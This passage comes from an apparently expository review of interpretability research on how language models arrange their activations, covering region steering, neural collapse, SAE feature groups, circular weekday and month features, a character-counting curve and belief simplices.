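Steering with a region meant replacing an activation x with (1 − α)x + αμ, moving it part of the way to the region's centre μ. The model then continued the phrase "I think that", and another language model rated the continuations for fluency and how well they matched the region's theme. On Gemma, the mixture's median score was about twice that of SAE latents. On Llama it was about a third higher overall, although the mixture did poorly at layer 8. A supervised method and a plain instruction in the prompt both scored higher than the mixture.

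One of their checks supports treating a centre as a location rather than a direction. When they added centres to the activations of one Gemma layer, as one would add a steering vector, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.12. Both scores are low, since the two ratings behind them go up to 2.

### Natural divisions or tiles

These results don't show that activation space has natural divisions. Suppose activations lay evenly along a line from cold to hot. A mixture with ten regions would cut the line into ten segments, each with a recognisable meaning such as "lukewarm", and steering towards a segment's centre would work. But the boundaries would be arbitrary, and a mixture with twenty regions would describe the line just as well.

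Much of the evidence fits this picture. Of 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent shared it with all three. Separate regions for happiness and surprise, for example, belonged to a wider neighbourhood of emotions. Adding regions lowered the reconstruction error but did not consistently improve steering, as one would expect if it only divided the same space into smaller regions. The result also depended on how Shafran and colleagues initialised the mixture, with an average distance between centres of 72, 108 or 144. They present nearby regions as jointly covering larger concepts, so they do not claim that each region is a natural unit.

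A more direct test of whether two regions are truly separate is to check whether activations are scarcer between their centres than near them. Another is to check whether the same boundaries recur when training starts from different centres or uses different texts.

Mudarisov and colleagues provide indirect evidence from the final activations of six models. They fitted several distributions to these activations and used each to predict how many final activations lie closer to a given middle-layer activation than the one it eventually becomes. In five models, a single stretched cloud predicted this number better than a mixture of several separate round clusters, though a mixture of stretched clusters might have done better. Final activations with the same top prediction were also closer together on average, but this can happen with or without gaps between the groups.

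Grouping may also be stronger in some parts of the space than in others. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, studied the token embeddings that start the residual stream. For each token, they took the 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of their variance. In GPT-2 Medium, the count was 508 for the number "56" and 577 for "police", compared with an average of 605 for random vectors. Tokens with counts below this average tended to have neighbours with related meanings, such as "cops" and "NYPD" for "police". The neighbours of word fragments such as "oit", which had a count of 635, had no clear shared meaning. Lee and colleagues judged the coherence of the neighbours by eye, and the differences in the counts are modest.

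### Neural collapse

Networks that sort inputs into fixed classes can develop much sharper divisions. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the extreme case in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four properties, all of which concern the last layer:

- All activations for a class converge on their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, so they form the corners of a regular simplex.
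- The weight vector that scores each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network therefore picks the class whose mean is nearest.

With K classes, the cosine similarity between any two centred means is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −1/3 for four. The corners of this simplex are average activations, not feature vectors as in the toy models of superposition. The means for cars and trucks are as far apart as those for cars and dogs, so the simplex doesn't show which classes are similar.

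Collapse requires balanced classes, consistent labels, no more than d + 1 classes in d dimensions, and training that continues well after the network stops making errors. Even classifiers may not be trained long enough to collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in image and text classifiers trained for the usual number of steps.

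#### Why language models are different

If we treat each next token as a class, language models violate all four conditions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so a regular simplex is impossible. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the same context can have several continuations. In TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories, a comma follows "Once upon a time" in only three quarters of cases. Developers rarely train on the same text more than a few times.

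Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on TinyStories to see how far they would move towards collapse anyway. In wider and longer-trained models, activations with the same next token were less spread out relative to the distances between class means. The means also lay more evenly around a sphere, but they did not line up with the unembedding vectors, and the angles between them became more variable.

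Part of the first trend may come from the measure. Wu and Papyan divide the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means, while the standard measure uses the square. Multiplying every activation by 10 therefore lowers their measure a hundredfold without changing the shape of the cloud the activations form. The class means did get longer as width and training increased. Abrahao traced a spurious hundredfold trend in earlier work to a measure of this kind.

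Abrahao also shows that a popular test for the simplex is empty. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If there are K of them, all of length r, expanding that square gives

0 = Kr² + the sum of the dot products over all K(K − 1) ordered pairs

The average dot product is therefore −r²/(K − 1), and the average cosine similarity is −1/(K − 1) for any arrangement. For example, four vectors pointing up, down, left and right have similarities of −1 for the two opposite pairs and 0 for the other four pairs, which average to −1/3. These vectors form a square, but their average similarity is the same as a tetrahedron's. To detect a simplex, one has to check that the individual similarities are all nearly equal.

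#### How much of the variance is in the groups

Abrahao split the variance of activations near the output of 14 models from three families into three parts. In all but GPT-2 XL, differences between activations with the same next token made up 79 to 91 per cent of the variance, differences between the averages for tokens in the same category 4 to 13 per cent, and differences between categories 4 to 12 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, the shares were 69, 4 and 28 per cent. The categories came from k-means with ten groups, but grouping by part of speech gave similar results. Under full collapse, the first share would be zero. That share showed no consistent trend with model size over a hundredfold range, so larger models do not seem to be approaching collapse.

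Two contexts may both continue with "the" but differ in what else could have followed. According to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), when contexts have several possible continuations, merging the activations of all contexts that share a next token does not minimise the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) connects the arrangement that does develop to a table of which words follow which contexts, and reports that the table's leading components correspond to concepts.

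Abrahao argues that the spread stores context, and proves a lower limit on the spread in a simplified case. If the choice between "cat" and "dog" depends on context, the activations must vary enough to express that choice. In the measurements, categories where the choice of token depended more on context had a larger spread between their tokens' average activations. Their total spread did not follow this pattern, so the results don't explain the largest part of the spread, which is the variation among activations with the same next token.

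#### Clusters that come and go during training

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied small transformers for which collapse is possible. One of their artificial languages has 800 inputs, each naming a shade of red or blue and a variant of one of four shapes. The model has to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicates that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

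Early in training, the activations nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape. After thousands more passes through the data, the larger models moved towards the regular simplex, where an activation's position depends only on its label. Activations can therefore cluster by meaning even when the outputs do not overlap, and further training can remove these clusters.

Real language models behave differently. In Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints, Abrahao found that the share of variance that lay between categories peaked at 15–21 per cent within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7 per cent by mid-training. It then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. The OLMo-2 models showed the same early peak, decline and partial recovery.

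### Groups of SAE features

Feature vectors may fall into groups too. Earlier studies noticed neighbourhoods of related SAE latents on UMAP plots. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for structure in the latents of Gemma 2 2B at three scales and compared the structure at each scale with a baseline.

#### Parallelograms

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to form. They computed the differences between pairs of latent vectors and clustered these differences with k-means, expecting one cluster for each relation, but found mostly noise.

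To find out why, they examined activations for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and capitals. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern did not form a good parallelogram at first, because the main component of the differences reflected word length and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. They then used linear discriminant analysis to find a subspace where pairs with the same relation have similar differences and pairs with different relations do not, and the parallelograms were much clearer there.

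However, the method uses the relation labels to choose the subspace, so some improvement is guaranteed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it could also produce tight clusters for invented relations, much as nonsense categories looked well separated in the last section. Testing the subspace on held-out pairs would show how much of the improvement is real. Either way, the clear examples are activations, so they don't show that SAE latents form parallelograms.

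#### Lobes

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether latents that are active in the same texts also have similar vectors. They recorded which of about 16,000 latents were active in each block of 256 tokens, using 50,000 documents. For each pair, they computed the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two on–off variables. If two latents are each active in 25 of 100 blocks and overlap in 20, then

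φ = (20·70 − 5·5) / (25·75) = 0.73

Here 70 is the number of blocks where neither latent is active, and each 5 is the number of blocks where only one is active. They divided the latents into groups using only these coefficients, not the vectors. One group was active mainly on code and mathematics and another on English prose. When they used three groups, the prose group split roughly into dialogue and scientific papers. On a t-SNE map, each group occupied its own area, which they call a lobe by analogy with the brain.

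They tested the grouping with two measurements rather than relying on the map. A linear classifier predicted a latent's group from its vector 74 standard deviations better than it did from random vectors. The groups also agreed with clusters computed from the vectors, by 954 standard deviations more than when they shuffled the cluster labels.

These results show that the vectors are related to when the latents are active, but with 16,000 latents even a weak relation would be many standard deviations from chance. They don't show that there are two or three natural lobes, because the clustering method returns however many groups the researcher specifies. Prieto and colleagues' experiments with word lists showed that a simple autoencoder also places words that occur together near one another, so vectors built from word counts would be a stronger baseline. The SAE may add to the effect when it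 splits one broad feature into several similar latents.

#### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the cloud of latent vectors with a round Gaussian cloud, which would have nearly the same variance along every principal component. In the real cloud, the variance fell roughly as a power of the component's rank. The exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, so the tenth component had about a third of the variance of the first. At layers 0 and 24, the exponents were about −0.25, so the tenth component had nearly 60 per cent of the variance of the first. The variance of the model's activations fell much more slowly than that of the latent vectors.

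This shows that the cloud is stretched, but a stretched cloud need not contain clusters. Li and colleagues tested for clusters by estimating the cloud's entropy and subtracting it from that of a Gaussian with the same covariance, a better baseline because it accounts for the stretching. By their definition, a larger difference means more clustering. However, they describe the middle layers as both the most clustered and the lowest on this measure, which cannot both be true, so it is unclear which layers are the most clustered.

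### Semantic axes and human ratings

Neighbouring features may also share a few broad dimensions without forming separate groups. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this with vectors built from prompts, rather than with SAE latents. For each of 360 words, they averaged a model's activations over four prompts about the word. They also built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. They compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated the same words on the same scales.

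In Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, a word's position along an axis correlated with its average human rating, with coefficients ranging from just over 0.3 on the weakest axes to more than 0.8 on the strongest. The angles between axes also matched the survey. For example, if people tended to rate beautiful things as soft, the beauty and softness axes had a positive cosine similarity. The first three principal components of the axes accounted for over 45 per cent of their variance in the smaller model and over 33 per cent in the larger one. If the axes were orthogonal and equally long, three components would account for 9 per cent.

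Orthogonality is again an easy baseline to beat. Kozlowski and Boutyline note that word vectors trained only on co-occurrence reproduce many human associations, so running the same analysis on such vectors would show how much of the match requires a language model.

Their steering experiment is more informative because it tests whether the angles affect the model's answers. They asked the model whether it associated a word, such as "piano", more with "soft" or "hard". While it processed the word, they added a vector for a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful also made "soft" more likely, and across all pairs of axes, these side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two axes. The side effects were much weaker in the larger model, but the intended effects were also about ten times weaker.

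## Circles, curves and surfaces that no single direction captures

An axis such as soft–hard gives every word a position on a line, but some properties don't fit on a line. Sunday comes just before Monday, but if the days were placed in order from Monday to Sunday along a single direction, those two would be the furthest apart. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension and found that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles.

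### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Activations that fill a plane need not represent a two-dimensional feature, because two separate one-dimensional features also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
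- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own axis and only one is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or a mixture. Points spread evenly around a unit circle are irreducible. Their two coordinates are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. The circle is not a mixture either, because no line contains more than two of its points.

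The weekdays are only seven points, however, and under a strict reading of the definition, any finite set of points is a mixture. A line through two corners of a heptagon contains two sevenths of the data. In practice, Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. The first is how much information the first coordinate gives about the second, at the rotation where it gives the least. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first measure and low on the second.

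Engels and colleagues looked for such features with SAEs. An SAE can represent a circle with many latents, each covering a short arc, and latents for neighbouring arcs have similar vectors. They therefore grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, three of 1,000 groups formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combination of the two measures. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

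The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected the overall strength of the feature. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's circles in three dimensions after removing differences in vector length, and found that they also weave up and down, which the two-dimensional plots don't show.

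### Adding days on a circle

A circle is a convenient shape for calendar arithmetic. Let Monday have an angle of 0° and each following day another 51.4°, a seventh of a full turn. Saturday is then at 257.1°. Four days correspond to 205.7°, and the sum is 462.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is Wednesday. With coordinates instead of angles, the same calculation is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

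sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

where α is the angle of the starting day and β the angle to add. The dot product of the result with each day's point is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other four days.

Engels and colleagues gave three models all 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and the 144 equivalent questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing. GPT-2 also has the circles, so their presence doesn't show that a model can calculate with them.

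To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers trained a probe that maps the activation on the day or month word to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to a different day or month and set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

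The plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as the trained probe at layer 8 of Mistral. It also worked two layers earlier, where the layer-8 probe had almost no effect. These results make it less likely that the circle is an artefact of fitting a probe to calendar questions.

These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add by rotating it. A later paper by Feucht and colleagues, cited in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), states in its title that Llama "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts".

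### Where the curves come from

Karkada and colleagues use word counts to explain why the months form a circle. They start from the same association score that Nava and Wyart used for hierarchies and assume that the score for two months depends only on the time between them, a property they call translation symmetry. They find that Wikipedia text follows it closely.

The four seasons are enough to show why this produces a circle. Suppose the association score is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the eigenvectors of the table are:

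| Eigenvector (before scaling) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

The first is the same for every season, so subtracting the mean removes it. The next two give each season a pair of coordinates: (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn. The seasons therefore lie on a circle in calendar order.

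With more points, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves that go round once, twice, three times and so on in a year. If the association falls off exponentially with time, the wave that goes round n times has an amplitude proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

Here σ measures how far the association reaches, on a scale where a year has length 2. If σ is 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first, and the third is about a third as large as the first. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a circle, and later components add ripples. By the same reasoning, a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, forms an open, rippled curve.

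The predicted shapes matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of language models. The months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the table, because enough other words are seasonal to put the months in order, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. For example, the symmetry of musical chords under transposition and inversion leads to the circle of fifths in learned chord vectors.

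Simple word vectors, like the bag-of-words model described earlier, thus produce a month circle without calendar arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word vectors, which don't change with context. In a language model, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

Modell and colleagues suggest why a curve might also be useful. The next layer starts by taking linear readings of the activation. If a value z between 0 and 1 lies along a straight line, every reading either rises or falls steadily with z. If the model stores z and z² in separate dimensions, the reading 4z − 4z² is 1 at z = 0.5 and 0 at both ends, so a single neuron can detect values near the middle.

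They also connect the curve's length to the meaning of the feature. Suppose the unit vectors for two values a small distance δ apart have a cosine similarity of 1 − cδ². The distance between those vectors is then √(2c)·δ. Summing these small steps gives a distance along the curve that is proportional to the distance between the values, even where the straight-line distance is not. In GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, the order along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the true order.

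### A curve that counts characters

The number of characters in a line usually isn't written in the text, so a language model has to compute it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this when it continues text with a fixed line width. To decide whether to start a new line, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word.

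The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to account for 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe after layer 1 still explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, so a good linear fit does not show that the count lies along one direction.

#### Why it bends

If a model represented 150 counts along one direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest counts would need very long vectors. Long vectors would not help, because normalisation removes most information about length. On a curve, the vectors for all counts can have similar lengths and still be well separated.

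Ideally, each count would be similar only to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest, but this would take far more than six dimensions. The ripples are a compromise. On a plain circle, two points 60° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If we add a second pair of coordinates that goes round twice as fast and rescale, the similarity at an angle Δ becomes

(cos Δ + cos 2Δ) / 2

The similarity is 0 at 60°, −0.5 at 90° and 0 again at 180°. Nearby points are now easier to distinguish, but points further away have negative similarities. Gurnee and colleagues observed this pattern, which they call ringing, in the average activations and in the probes. They also reproduced it in a simulation where points on a sphere attract their close neighbours and repel all others, so ringing doesn't require anything specific to text.

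#### Comparing two counts

Certain attention heads compare the current count with the line width, which the model stores at earlier line breaks. A simplified version puts both numbers on a circle, with 2° per character. Suppose the head rotates the current count c forward by 10° before taking its dot product with the line width k. The attention score is then

cos(2(k − c) − 10°), with the angle in degrees

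This is largest when five characters remain on the line (k − c = 5), whatever the line width. With one dimension, the head could only multiply c by k, and that product does not peak near the end of the line.

The real heads rotate the curve by different amounts. One head gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of several heads' outputs distinguished the two cases. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

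Removing the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned a similar task. The counting curve emerged at about the same time as accurate line breaks, and removing its subspace did more damage as training went on.

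### Other counts and other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. In Llama 3.1 8B, three components explained 97 per cent of the variance between the average activations. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent of line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7 per cent for the larger GPT-2 XL, so size alone did not determine which models could do the task.

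The curves made about one turn over 155 characters. T-Tech notes that this matches the 150-character line length used throughout its tests, so the period may reflect the range of counts tested rather than a unit the models use.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (July 2026), Bassi and Tomar tested whether other ordered quantities also form curves. They studied bracket nesting depth, indentation in Python code, rows and columns in tables, and the size of numbers, using two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component explained more than 90 per cent of the variance between the averages. Indentation needed two or three components. The size of numbers needed four or five, and the averages showed no clear order.

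In Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, while depth 0 had a direction of its own. One such outlier can make a single component dominate even if the remaining values form no sequence, so the result for brackets is less orderly than the single component suggests. Probes also recovered the depth of new tokens only 53 to 57 per cent of the time.

Bassi and Tomar also caution that a curve through average activations need not pass near any single token's activation. This applies to the counting curve too. Suppose the tokens with value 1 lie at (1, 5) and (1, −5), those with value 2 at (2, 5) and (2, −5), and so on. The averages (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on form a straight line, but every token is 5 units away from it.

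They also took the part of an activation in the three main dimensions of the averages and replaced it with the same part from a token with a different value. This reduced probe accuracy at least 28 times as much as swapping three random dimensions did. So the information is concentrated in those dimensions, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model's output changed.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

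Each SAE latent is a straight direction, so the SAE must combine several to build a curve. Strengths can't be negative, so two latents cover only part of a circle around the origin, but three latents 120° apart can rebuild all of it. A point halfway between two of them requires both latents at a strength of 1. Alternatively, the SAE could give each weekday its own latent, so that each day needs only one latent at a strength of 1. If the dictionary has room, the penalty on the strengths favours the second solution.

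*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. In *capture*, a small group of latents spans the whole shape, and the same group is active for every point on it. In *shattering*, the clearest form of tiling, each latent covers its own region. In *dilution*, latents cover different but overlapping ranges, so several are active at each point but no small group accounts for the whole shape. For days of the week, dilution could mean one latent for Saturday, another for weekends and a third for the second half of the week.

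They prove that an idealised sparse decoder with a low reconstruction error will capture a shape lying in k dimensions if k latents span those dimensions and no two latents in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. This limit is 0.33 for a circle in a plane and only 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions. A trained SAE is not guaranteed to behave like the idealised decoder.

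In a test on artificial data, each point was a sum of points from a few of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. Allowing fewer broke the shapes into small pieces, while allowing more spread each shape across too many latents.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct shapes such as the curve for years. Accuracy kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupied, which indicates dilution. Some latents responded to a particular last digit of the year, so they were active once a decade, while others carried information about the decade.

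The labels of individual latents may not show what such a group has in common. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The SAE latents that reconstruct this curve have labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and the word "correlation", none of which refer to rhyme. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, latents for cold weather and for extreme heat cover opposite ends of one temperature curve.

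To find these groups without knowing the shape in advance, Bhalla and colleagues estimated a coupling for every pair of latents. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other, after allowing for how often each is active. The couplings separated the latents for colours, days and temperature, but cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues based their search on, did not. This comparison used only three latents for each shape. The method also found a shape nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

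Gurnee and colleagues view the individual features more favourably. Ten features covered the counting curve, with about two active for most counts, and interpolating between them closely reconstructed the curve. The researchers also found the curve through these features.

### Steering along a curve

If a feature's values lie on a curve, adding a fixed vector moves an activation off the curve. On the weekday circle, the straight path from Tuesday to Friday passes 0.22 radii from the centre, where the scores for the seven days differ little. The path along the circle goes through Wednesday and Thursday instead.

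Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. One of their test cases was a small video model that predicts the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. The model's encoder turns each frame into 64 activations. As the car moves from the left wall to the goal on the right, these activations trace a curve that bends back on itself, so the activations for the wall and the goal end up next to each other.

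The researchers averaged the activations for each car position and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved an activation along this curve from position −0.4 to 0.4, the car in the predicted frames travelled smoothly up the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two activations instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

They also reported that distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the model's outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. Some of this agreement is built in, because they calculated the "output" probability of each position from the distance between the activation and the average for that position. The predicted frames are better evidence. (In Goodfire's interactive demonstration, the frames on screen are blends of the 20 nearest real states, so blur there only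 means that no real state is close.)

The tests on language models used Llama 3.1 8B and real output probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one curve to the activations at layer 28 and another to the model's answers to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The table gives the correlation between distances in the two spaces, and how far steering moved the output probabilities from the curve of normal answers:

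| Values | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, along curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the curved path passes through the average activation for every intermediate value, and the curve of normal answers passes through the average answers for the same values. Straight segments joining those average activations might do nearly as well, in which case the benefit would come from passing through the averages and not from the smoothness of the curve.

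In a second experiment, the researchers worked in reverse, choosing a path along the curve of normal answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found lay closer to the fitted activation curve than a straight line did, although the search covered only 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted that curve.

They also assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk over it. The activations formed a bent sheet. Steering along one dimension of the sheet changed either the row or the column of the position in the grid and left the other nearly unchanged. Word statistics from training can't explain this arrangement directly, because the grid existed only in the prompt.

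In all of these language tasks, the values have a known order and the answer names the value. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested broader behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy, and nobody knows whether those have a curve to follow.

### Whether curves refute the linear representation hypothesis

The answer depends on which claim the hypothesis is supposed to make. Engels and colleagues separate two: that each feature lies along one dimension, and that an activation is a sum of a small number of features. Their circles contradict the first. They propose to keep the second by letting each term of the sum lie in a small subspace, nearly orthogonal to the subspaces of other features. Modell and colleagues write this as

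activation = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

Here ρ is still the strength of a feature, but v is now a unit vector that can move within the feature's subspace as the feature's value changes. If v is fixed, this is the original hypothesis.

A defender of directions can even argue that the circle is just two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. A linear probe can read each one, and adding vectors along both can change the represented day to any other. Engels and colleagues themselves call their features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

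The objection to this defence is that neither direction is a feature in its own right. The cosine of the weekday can be high or low, but it is not a property that grows stronger, and it has no use without the sine. The two also can't vary independently, because most combinations of their values do not lie on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues place such shapes outside the hypothesis because it explains directions and strengths but not why neighbouring values lie close together. Besides circles, Lee and colleagues list spirals and the concentric layers in a recurrent network as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis.

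The wider claim that features are shapes in subspaces is hard to refute unless someone specifies the shape in advance, because any cloud of points lies in some subspace and has some shape. Bhalla and colleagues call their use of the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope", and they present the sum of curved shapes as a model to reason with, not an established fact about networks.

Testing the surviving part of the hypothesis would require changing two features together and checking whether their contributions still add. Most of the interventions above change one feature at a time, and the counting study comes closest to such a test. Gurnee and colleagues added the average vector for each number of characters remaining to the average vector for each word length, then drew a flat boundary through the sums. On real text, that boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above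 one that didn't 91 per cent of the time.

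## Belief simplices: positions in a polytope that stand for probabilities

The text so far determines the number of characters in a line exactly, but it often leaves other things uncertain, and a good predictor has to track how likely each possibility is. Because these probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, they give the position of a point in a simplex with one corner for each possibility. Since 2024, researchers have found such simplices in transformers trained on artificial sequences and have begun to look for them in ordinary language models.

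### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model is a simple process for generating sequences of tokens. At each step it is in one of a few hidden states. It emits a token with probabilities that depend on that state, then moves to its next state with probabilities that depend only on the current one. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Suppose there are two states, and the process switches between them with probability 0.1 after each token. The first state emits the token A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. Otherwise they emit B. An observer who knows these numbers but not the current state starts by giving each state a probability of 0.5. If the first token is A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first state to

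0.5·0.8 / (0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.3) = 0.727

The process may then switch states, so the probability that it is in the first state for the next token is 0.727·0.9 + 0.273·0.1 = 0.682.

The pair (0.682, 0.318) is the observer's belief state, where "belief" means a probability distribution over hidden states. It gives a probability of 0.682·0.8 + 0.318·0.3 = 0.641 that the next token is A. An observer who kept only the most likely state would predict A with probability 0.8, which is too high. Counting the tokens isn't enough either, because their order matters. The probability of the first state is 0.404 after A followed by B, and 0.505 after B followed by A. The belief state is enough, because two texts that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for everything that could follow.

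In matrix form, the update is

η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η is the belief written as a row vector, and entry (i, j) of T(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. In the example, T(A) has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by T(A) gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives (0.682, 0.318) again.

With two states, every belief is a point on a line segment. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state and the centre stands for complete uncertainty. The three probabilities are the point's barycentric coordinates.

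The claim that activations form a belief simplex is more specific than the earlier claim about category simplices, whose shape even random vectors reproduce. If we know the process that generates the texts, we can calculate where in the simplex each text's activation should lie.

### A fractal in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

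If the belief starts at the centre of the triangle, the token A moves it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a B after that moves it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle that leans towards one corner. The next token does the same to the result, so the possible beliefs form a fractal of copies within copies.

The researchers trained a small transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token, without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then calculated the exact belief for every possible input and used ordinary regression to fit a linear probe that predicts the belief's three probabilities from the activation. The probe mapped the last layer's activations to points in a triangle, and these points closely reproduced the fractal.

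A probe with 64 inputs might fit such a pattern by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked almost as well on the other 80 per cent. When they paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, which kept the fractal as the target but removed its link to the input, the probe mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

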